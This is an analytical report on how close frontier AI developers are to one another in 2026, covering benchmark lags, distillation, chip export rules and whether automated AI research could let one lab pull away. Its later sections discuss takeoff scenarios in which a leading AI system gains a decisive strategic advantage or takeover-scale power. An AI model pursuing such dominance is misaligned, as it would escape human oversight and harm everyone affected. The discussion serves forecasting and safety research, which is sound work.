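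The table shows each company's best released model in Epoch's data at the end of April 2026.

| Company | Model | Score | Points behind | Months behind at the average pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

By the same scores, the leader changed four times in less than four months. Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro and lost it in December to GPT-5.2. It regained the lead in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost it again in March to GPT-5.4 Pro. Leaders lasted far longer in the Japanese industries Sutton studied, although he measured sales rather than technology.

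Some of these changes may not be real, because the scores are too uncertain to rank models this close together. GPT-5.5 Pro's range is 156 to 167, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 154 to 165. The rankings also depend on which tests are included. In Epoch's figures from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but in the figures from May 2026 it is slightly behind.

Later rankings show a similarly close contest. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the top two places on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis in mid-July 2026. By the start of September, another closed model was one point ahead of Fable 5, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which put the best open-weight model three points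 behind the leader and two behind Fable 5.

### Chinese and American models

Every model that has set a new high on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Up to December 2025, the best Chinese models were seven months behind on average, according to Epoch, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch's scores for spring 2026 give a similar result. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, and it scored 151.6. The first American model to score that high was Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 7.8 points more, which is almost seven months of progress at the average pace. Kimi K2.6's lag is therefore five months if measured from the date an American model first reached its score, or almost seven if measured by converting its gap with GPT-5.5 Pro into time.

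The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that the model was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

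Some press reports give a far smaller gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure comes from the financial research service Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May, before DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a similar figure of 2.7% for March, from Stanford University's *AI Index*.

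### Open-weight and closed models

The gap between open-weight and closed models is distinct from the gap between Chinese and American models, though people often treat them as the same because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Alibaba has kept some of its Qwen models closed, and American companies including OpenAI and Google have released open-weight ones.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models on Epoch's index by an average of four months between January and May 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. Epoch's previous analysis, from October 2025, had found a lag of three months, so open-weight models were not catching up on this measure.

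Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that recent open-weight models perform on cybersecurity tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The current lag is longer on tasks with many steps. On 70 tests of particular skills, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed most like a model 4.3 months older, but in a simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as one almost seven months older.

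Tom's Hardware took its headline from a September report by Mozilla, the non-profit that backs the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months by comparing the longest tasks each model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

| Comparison | Source and date | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second American companies | Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2.7 points | About 2 months |
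| Chinese and American models | Epoch AI, average from 2023 to 2025 | – | 7 months |
| | Epoch AI's scores, April 2026 | 7.8 points | 5 to 7 months |
| | CAISI, April 2026 | 460 points | 8 months |
| | Stanford, March 2026 | 2.7% | – |
| | Bloomberg Intelligence, September 2026 | About 3% | – |
| Open-weight and closed models | Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | 8 points | 4 months |
| | UK AI Security Institute, July 2026, cybersecurity only | – | 4 to 7 months |
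| | Mozilla, September 2026 | 3 points on the Artificial Analysis index | 4.4 months |

### Why estimates of the Chinese lag differ

The choice of tests can change the estimated lead by half a year. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro did about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its own tests before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that developers could not have trained on. The largest differences appeared on those two and on a test of hacking skills.

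| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, largely unpublished) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

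This pattern probably has two causes. When every strong model scores above 90%, a test has little room left to show a difference. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, deliberately or not, and a hidden test measures how much of the improvement carries over to new problems.

Assessments of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, varied even more. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot published. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the tests.

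A week after the release, British and American government evaluators published their own results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators also asked models to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. These tests cover only one field, and the evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what they could do. Still, the results show that Kimi K3 was more than a few weeks behind in at least this field.

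Percentages are the least informative way to express the gap, because they depend on where a scale starts. Kimi K2.6 was 5% behind GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was 37% behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's, mostly because the two indexes use different scales. Ratings based on votes have the same problem. If the leader has 1,500 points and its rival is 2.7% behind, they are about 40 points apart, so the leader should win 56% of comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the percentage gap to 1.6% without changing any of the predicted results.

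The measured lag also depends on the date, because a follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model. Suppose a follower releases a model every six months, and each one matches what the leader had four months earlier. The lag is four months on release day and grows to ten just before the next release, for an average of seven. An estimate made in the week of a release can therefore be months lower than an average over several years, and both can be correct.

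Other figures in the press do not measure the Chinese lag. The four months in Tom's Hardware's headline is Mozilla's figure for open-weight models. The "two to three months" that China Daily quotes is the judgement of Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The largest recent figure, "up to nine months", is in the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and refers to a possible future lag.

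### Whether the field is converging

The longest record of how the gaps between frontier AI developers have grown or shrunk comes from LM Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, like those in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analysed these ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, across eight categories including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%.

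A longer list of models can shrink these gaps by itself. If 100 models are spread evenly over 400 points, the 10th is about 36 points behind the first. With 200 models over the same range, the 10th is only 18 points behind. Raman and colleagues also counted developers, which is a better test. The number with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points rose 1.4-fold. The gaps therefore didn't narrow just because the same few companies released more models, though the number of companies has also grown.

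Votes may also understate the differences between strong models. Most people ask fairly ordinary questions, and when both models answer well, the vote depends on taste. Suppose the better model wins 90% of the votes on hard requests, which is a lead of 382 points, and 50% on easy ones. If 20% of requests are hard, it wins 58% of all votes and leads by 56 points overall. If both models then improve until only 10% of requests are hard, and the better one still wins 90% of those, its overall lead falls to 28 points even though its lead on hard requests hasn't changed.

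This may be why the Arena gaps halved while the lag of open-weight models on Epoch's index did not shrink. Users who mainly want help with everyday questions do have more good models to choose from, but a smaller Arena gap is weak evidence that followers are closer to the leaders in hacking or long programming tasks.

#### Whether developers improve most where they are behind

Raman and colleagues then tested whether a larger deficit predicts a larger improvement. They examined 106 cases in which one of 12 developers replaced its highest-rated model with a new one. For each category, they compared the old model's deficit against the best rival with the new model's improvement. A 10-point larger deficit was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The estimated relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

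Chance could produce such a pattern through regression to the mean. If a model's rating is 10 points too low because of an unlucky run of votes, its deficit looks 10 points too large. Its successor's rating probably won't have the same error, so the improvement also looks 10 points too large.

Raman and colleagues estimated in two ways how much of the pattern comes from luck in the voting. First, they used the uncertainty that LM Arena publishes for each rating to calculate how much of the pattern rating errors would create, and subtracted it. This reduced the estimate only from 4.87 to 4.80 points. Second, they randomly split 116,257 individual votes into two halves and calculated each model's rating separately from each half. The models were the same in both halves, so any apparent catching up from one to the other had to be noise. It came to about 1 point for every 10 points of deficit.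 The votes covered only four months and three of the eight categories, but the result suggests that luck explains at most about a fifth of the pattern.

The finding is still weaker evidence of catching up with the leader than it first appears. The calculation adjusts for each developer's usual deficit in each category, so it shows what happens when a developer is further behind than usual. A company could fit the pattern perfectly while always staying 100 points behind.

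Raman and colleagues also separated the two causes of a large deficit, a weak model and a strong rival. Developers improved more after a weak model. The researchers found no evidence that developers' next models were better after facing a stronger rival, as one might expect if followers were mainly learning from the leader or working harder in response to it. The simplest reading is that developers fix the weaknesses in their own models.

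Their theoretical explanation is diminishing returns. If each further improvement costs more than the last, the developer that is behind gets more progress for the same money. Under their conditions, the follower closes at least a fixed share of the gap in each period. This has the same effect as diffusion in Gan's equation, but the follower doesn't have to copy anyone. The model cannot show whether followers become discouraged, because each developer in it considers only the current period, not whether the whole race is worth finishing.

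The companies' models still have different strengths, even as their ratings converge. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are relatively strong at following instructions and handling long requests, and Google's and Meta's at creative writing and extended conversation. Usage has also spread out. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies, the effective number of developers sharing the traffic rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure gives little weight to developers with tiny shares.

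### What narrows the gaps

Much of the leaders' knowledge reaches followers through distillation, in which a follower sends a leader's AI model a large number of questions and tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower doesn't learn how the leader built its model, but it gets millions of examples of good work for much less than it would cost to produce them itself.

The clearest sign that distillation matters is a delay at the Chinese developer Z.AI after distillation became harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to detect and block the practice. In November 2026, Z.AI missed its planned date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).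 This is one anonymous account of one model, so it does not show how much of the Chinese developers' progress came from distillation.

A follower that distils a model can copy only the answers the model will give. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so followers can distil less from them in that field. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general tests.

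Open weights help followers even more directly. A company that downloads the best open-weight model and improves it starts about four months behind the frontier, however late it enters. As long as someone keeps releasing such models, a newcomer with enough hardware doesn't have to be much further behind than the best open model. Leaders gain little from these releases because they already have better models.

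Developers also learn from published research, as OpenAI did from Google's paper on the transformer. Moonshot planned to release a research paper along with Kimi K3's weights. Staff who leave take unpublished knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists it as one of the three main competitors at the frontier.

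Reaching a given level of capability also takes less computation over time. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, a July 2025 model that took an estimated 86 times as much computation. Epoch labels its figures for the two American models speculative, but the difference would still be large if they were off by a factor of two or three. Some of the reduction may come from distillation, in which a follower trains on a leader's answers, because the estimates count only the follower's own training and not the computation the leader used to produce those answers.

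Lower costs also help the leaders, who can use the same methods with more hardware. Lower costs narrow the lead mainly in that they let a follower with a small budget keep competing.

### What widens the gaps

Computing power is the leaders' most obvious advantage, and the US government has tried to preserve it since October 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese developers got around the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power this way.

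Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). It usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses overseas access entirely. The Business Times carried the Reuters report and Faisal's article retells it, so neither independently confirms it. According to the same report, the rule could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 into 2027.

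A longer interval between releases would increase a company's average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. If the follower in the earlier example released a model every year instead of every six months, it would be ten months behind on average instead of seven. China's overall lag would grow by less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

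Chip controls mainly slow a follower's own research, while limits on distillation slow the spread of the leader's advances to the follower. Gan's example of a follower whose lag settles at six months shows why this difference matters.

| Restriction | Where the lag settles |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Own research halved | 6.75 months |
| Diffusion reduced by a quarter | 8 months |
| Both | 9 months |

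In this example, a fairly modest limit on copying sets the follower back more than losing half of its own research does. With both restrictions, the follower would be about eight months behind after a year. The numbers are illustrative, and the two restrictions overlap in practice because a follower also needs chips to train a model on the answers of another developer's model.

Chinese developers have ways to respond. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Four days after the new rule took effect, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. But China's chipmakers use different and often incompatible software. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that this forces developers to spend extra time adapting their models.

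American developers also have an advantage in funding. Stanford's *AI Index* put private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global. Chinese developers attract many users but earn less from each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to early October 2026 and processed about 85 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At one dollar per million tokens, that would bring in $85 million, and anyone can host an open-weight model and keep the fee. A follower that charges very little may gain a large market share without the profits to pay for its next model.

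Usage could also widen a lead if developers learn from what customers ask and where models fail. There is little sign so far that this concentrates the market. On OpenRouter, models within 150 points of the Arena leader receive 70% of the traffic, but more developers share it than before. OpenRouter handles only a small part of AI use and mostly serves programmers who can switch models easily. The advantage may be stronger among people who use one company's assistant every day.

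### Whether small leads have made anyone quit

Google, Meta and xAI have all kept training new models through periods when they were behind, which suggests that a lead of a few months does not make all rivals give up. Some smaller companies have left the frontier. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had trained its own large models, and Inflection turned to other business.

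More companies have entered the race than have visibly left it. Xiaomi, which is best known for phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic. Meituan entered in June 2026. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models. Most of these companies would have had no reason to start if they had expected a lead of a few months to decide the race.

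This industry lacks several of the conditions that make a small lead decisive. Companies behind the leader still earn revenue, because customers buy models that are cheaper or better at particular tasks. The lead changed hands four times between November 2025 and March 2026, which suggests that the leader does not stay the favourite. Followers can use open weights and distillation instead of repeating all of the leader's work. Competitors also have different goals. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and some firms may train models mainly to avoid depending on a rival or a foreign government. Such firms can reasonably continue when a company that depended on selling models would stop.

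Past work clearly helps AI developers, since they reuse data, software and experienced staff. It is less clear whether the race is profitable for more than one company, because investors are still paying for much of it. If investors became less willing to pay, the weaker companies might drop out quickly, and the order in which they left would depend more on their finances than on who was a few months ahead.

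Comparisons of frontier developers also leave out firms that never tried to become one, as in any industry. Many large companies could have afforded to train a frontier model but chose to buy access to one instead. Some of them may have decided they were already too far behind.

The restrictions of November 2026 put more pressure on followers than a lead of a few months does, because they threaten the chips and distillation that kept followers close. So far, reports about Moonshot and Z.AI describe delays rather than decisions to stop.

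## Whether automating AI research would let the leading developer pull away

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, which could end the pattern of frontier developers staying within a few months of one another. The argument is that a better model speeds up research on the next one, and the developer that built it can use it before rivals can. That developer's research would then accelerate first, and its lead would grow.

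The gap in progress can widen, though, without the lead in time growing. Suppose two developers are two months apart, and a new model lets its owner do research at 1.7 times the old pace. For two months only the leader has such a model, and the gap grows from 2 to 3.4 months of progress at the old pace. Then the follower reaches the same level and speeds up too. It now covers those 3.4 months of progress in two months, so it is still two months behind, as the growth law implies. The leader pulls away only if it can do something decisive within those two months, or if the follower fails to speed up when it reaches that level.

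### Takeoff and the usual lag

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom focuses on what the leader could do before the follower catches up. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than any human. Its speed depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving the system and how hard the system is to improve. That effort can rise steeply once the AI does most of the work itself.

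Bostrom expected rival projects to be a few months to a few years apart. A takeoff lasting days would therefore probably end before the second project began its own, while one lasting decades would involve many projects at once. With a takeoff of months or years, either could happen. In one of his examples, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If its rival is six months behind, the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival's AI drives most of its own improvement.

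It is unclear whether three months would be enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The United States did not dominate its rivals during its four-year nuclear monopoly. A superintelligent system might need much less time, but it would still have to act through factories, networks and people.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that no single project would suddenly pull far ahead of the others. In his view, many groups are trying to build powerful AI, so several will have systems that are mediocre at AI research before anyone has an excellent one. The mediocre systems will already have sped up the whole field, so the next model will give its owner only a modest further advantage. Christiano still expected very fast growth by historical standards, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

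Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied in 2019 with *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage*, which argues that a gradual takeoff can still be fast compared with the lag between competitors. The size of the leader's advantage depends on how much progress happens during that lag. If capability doubles every four years, a six-month lead makes the leader 9% more capable. If it doubles every year, the same lead makes the leader 41% more capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as capable. A leader could therefore become dominant even on Christiano's smooth curve, though rivals and governments would have more warning and more time to copy, combine or interfere.

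### Whether improvements stay where they are made

The follower's chances of catching up also depend on whether it can obtain the leader's improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008.

Yudkowsky thought a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. In his view, intelligence depends on a fairly small number of deep insights, and a system that has them can rewrite itself repeatedly, with each improved version producing the next. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where a tiny change turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows. The improvements would mostly stay within the project, because a change to one AI's design might be useless to an AI with a different design, and because the project would have little reason to sell what it could use itself.

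Hanson thought that useful intelligence consists of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no project could produce more than a small part of them alone. He expected AI projects to copy, learn from and buy from one another, as firms do now, so growth might become very fast, but the whole economy would share it. He also expected groups that shared their work to outpace those that kept it to themselves.

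AI development up to 2026 has looked more like Hanson's picture in one important respect. Several companies use closely related designs, so an improvement at one is often useful at another, and the leaders are only months apart. But Yudkowsky's position was mainly about what happens after AI takes over the research, and AI has only partly done so. Companies have also become more secretive as their knowledge has become more valuable.

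### Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

Even if knowledge spreads slowly, the leader's acceleration will fade if each advance makes the next one much harder. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from past data that if AI systems could do all the work of AI research, better AI could speed up research enough to overcome these diminishing returns.

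The threshold is easiest to see with software efficiency, or how much useful AI work the same computer can do. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 78% more research than the one before. But each doubling also lets the same computers run twice as much AI research labour, so the next doubling takes 1.78/2, or 89%, as long. When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 138% more research and 19% longer than the one before.

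Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates this loop with a fixed amount of computing power. The results depend on how much full automation speeds up research at first, the value of *r*, and how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. Forethought's central guess for *r* was 1.2, but its range ran from 0.4 to 3.6, from well below the threshold to well above it. Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that such a loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

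These figures are informed guesses, because nobody has measured *r* well. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing estimates rest on weak data and on models that may have the wrong form. It finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns are high enough, and recommends experiments to measure them.

#### The computing bottleneck

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments. Infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed, unless they found ways to learn more from each experiment. Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so the waiting time could shrink as well.

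Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on past spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power, and their two models gave conflicting results. In the basic model, a developer could largely make up for scarce computing power with more labour, which would allow software progress to keep accelerating on existing chips. The second model took into account that experiments near the frontier need ever larger models. In that version, more labour could not make up for the shortage, so limited computing power would slow progress.

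If computing power is the bottleneck, automated research favours whoever has the most chips. A follower that reached the leader's old level with half the hardware would speed up less than the leader did, so its lag would grow.

### When an advance leads to more than one further advance

Burtsev states the threshold in a way that also applies to several developers at once. His "reproduction number" compares how much an advance helps later research with how much harder the remaining research has become:

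*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is the potential boost to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing and integration into the next system, and σ is how fast research gets harder. If an advance could raise later productivity by 10%, 60% of that boost survives, and the remaining research becomes 5% harder, then *R* is 6/5, or 1.2. The effects of small advances grow from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

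More staff and chips speed up research without changing *R*, so fast progress is weak evidence that a developer has crossed the threshold. A developer that has just crossed it may also show no visible acceleration. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast an advance can grow. With *R* at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, it can grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year, however much research the developer does.

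Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback, with a half-year delay before an advance speeds up research. The last column adds a follower on the same path, six months behind the leader.

| Feedback | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence | Follower's position when the leader reaches superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 72.0 | 99% of the way in time from human level to superintelligence |
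| Weak (*a* = 3) | 12.9 | 11.8 | 96% of the way |
| Strong (*a* = 6) | 8.4 | 2.7 | 81% of the way |
| Very strong (*a* = 15) | 4.5 | 0.45 | Not yet at human level |

The last row resembles Bostrom's example, and the first three resemble Christiano's expectation of close competitors. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour, not to estimate the real strength. In every scenario, research eventually becomes so hard that *R* falls below 1, which gives followers a chance to catch up unless the leader has already used its advantage.

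### How much AI already speeds up research

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its previous rate.

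Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The lower figure could mean that the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later improvement look too large, or that other developers tuned their models more closely to the tests.

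METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. In August it reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated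 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

AI will probably improve fastest at well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models on the tasks. Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing which research question to pursue, may be slower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company delegates a growing share of development to AI but does not yet have a system that designs its successor on its own.

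#### From faster staff to faster progress

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's figures to estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives roughly the same result, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.

A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress requires a much larger increase in how fast researchers work, because computing power doesn't speed up with them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. It reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the figure at about eight, and that Anthropic had said doubling would take roughly ten times the boost it was then seeing, which Redwood interprets as about 40. If progress rises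 as a fixed power of staff speed, these figures imply that a 1.7-fold acceleration would require staff to work about 3.4, 4.9 or 17 times as fast, respectively.

| Source of the estimate | Staff speed-up needed to double progress | Staff speed-up needed for 1.7 times the progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 3.4 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 4.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier statement | 40 times | 17 times |

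Anthropic's earlier statement is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate unless AI made Anthropic's staff more than ten times as fast within months. It seems more likely that the company had underestimated how much progress would speed up if its staff worked faster, or that METR's estimate is too high.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts a great deal in response to METR's report. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that their expectations had hardly moved. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. By 10 November, all of them expected AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Extending the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed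 for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

These methods partly depend on the same uncertain measurement. If the true acceleration is 1.3, which METR said would not surprise it, there is much less reason for the new forecasts.

METR's estimate also compares Anthropic with its own past rather than with its rivals. If Anthropic had doubled its speed in October 2025 while its rivals continued as before, it would have gained about six months of ordinary progress on them by April 2026, or roughly seven points on Epoch's index. But at the end of that month its best released model was third, 3.2 points behind OpenAI's. Either the rivals had sped up too, or Anthropic had started further behind, or some of its progress was in models it had not released.

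### Closed laboratories and shared results

When AI improvements pass between developers, the whole field can accelerate even if no single developer would on its own. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each unit of advance at either one produces 0.8 units of further advance there and 0.3 at the other. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 for acceleration, while either alone would have only 0.8.

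In Burtsev's equations, the gap between these laboratories shrinks while their combined progress accelerates. If one makes an unexpected advance, the effect on the gap depends on the part it keeps minus the part it passes on, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is well below 1. Two sealed laboratories, each with a reproduction number of 1.1, would accelerate at the same collective rate, but an unexpected advance at one would widen the gap between them. The same collective acceleration can therefore produce one dominant developer or several close competitors, depending on how much of each advance reaches other developers.

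Burtsev simulated larger networks of this kind. In the first, the leading laboratory is exactly at the threshold, its two rivals are below it, and the three exchange little. In the second, all three developers are below the threshold but exchange a lot. In the third, competing blocs work harder, but exchange between them is weaker and uneven. The times are for whichever developer gets there first.

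| Network | Research effort | Delay before an advance speeds up research | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Competing blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 8.97 | 4.45 |

The gaps between laboratories widen gradually in the closed network. The open network goes from human level to superintelligence in less than half the time the closed one takes, even though its members do less research and take longer to benefit from each advance. This agrees with Hanson's expectation that sharing wins. It also means secrecy would hurt a closed leader, because it would miss what others discover. But Burtsev chose the amounts of exchange by hand, and in a real industry one laboratory could keep its own results secret while learning from everyone else's.

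Nobody has measured how fast research methods pass between frontier developers. The four-month lag of open-weight models suggests that capability still spread quickly in early 2026, although developers can reach the same level without copying. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. This suggests Anthropic thought rivals did not yet have the knowledge and could use it. But secrecy doesn't prevent theft, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the finished model.

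### Leads that outsiders cannot see

A developer has a new model to itself only until it sells access. Rivals can then use the model to write their own code and can try to distil it by training their own models on its outputs. An unreleased model might let its developer work at 1.7 times the old pace, while the best models rivals can buy let them work at 1.4 times. In that case, holding the model back for six months would gain the developer 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months of progress over its rivals, measured at the old pace. The gain would be much larger if the unreleased model could replace researchers and the public models could not.

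Release dates can also hide the size of a lead. Suppose a follower releases a model four months after the leader releases one just as good. If the leader had finished its model six months before release and the follower only one month before, the true lag is nine months. If the delays were reversed, the follower would have finished its model a month before the leader.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how such a delay affects two firms that could both gain from restraint. Each firm's capability raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' full speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay, when the other deploys a model.

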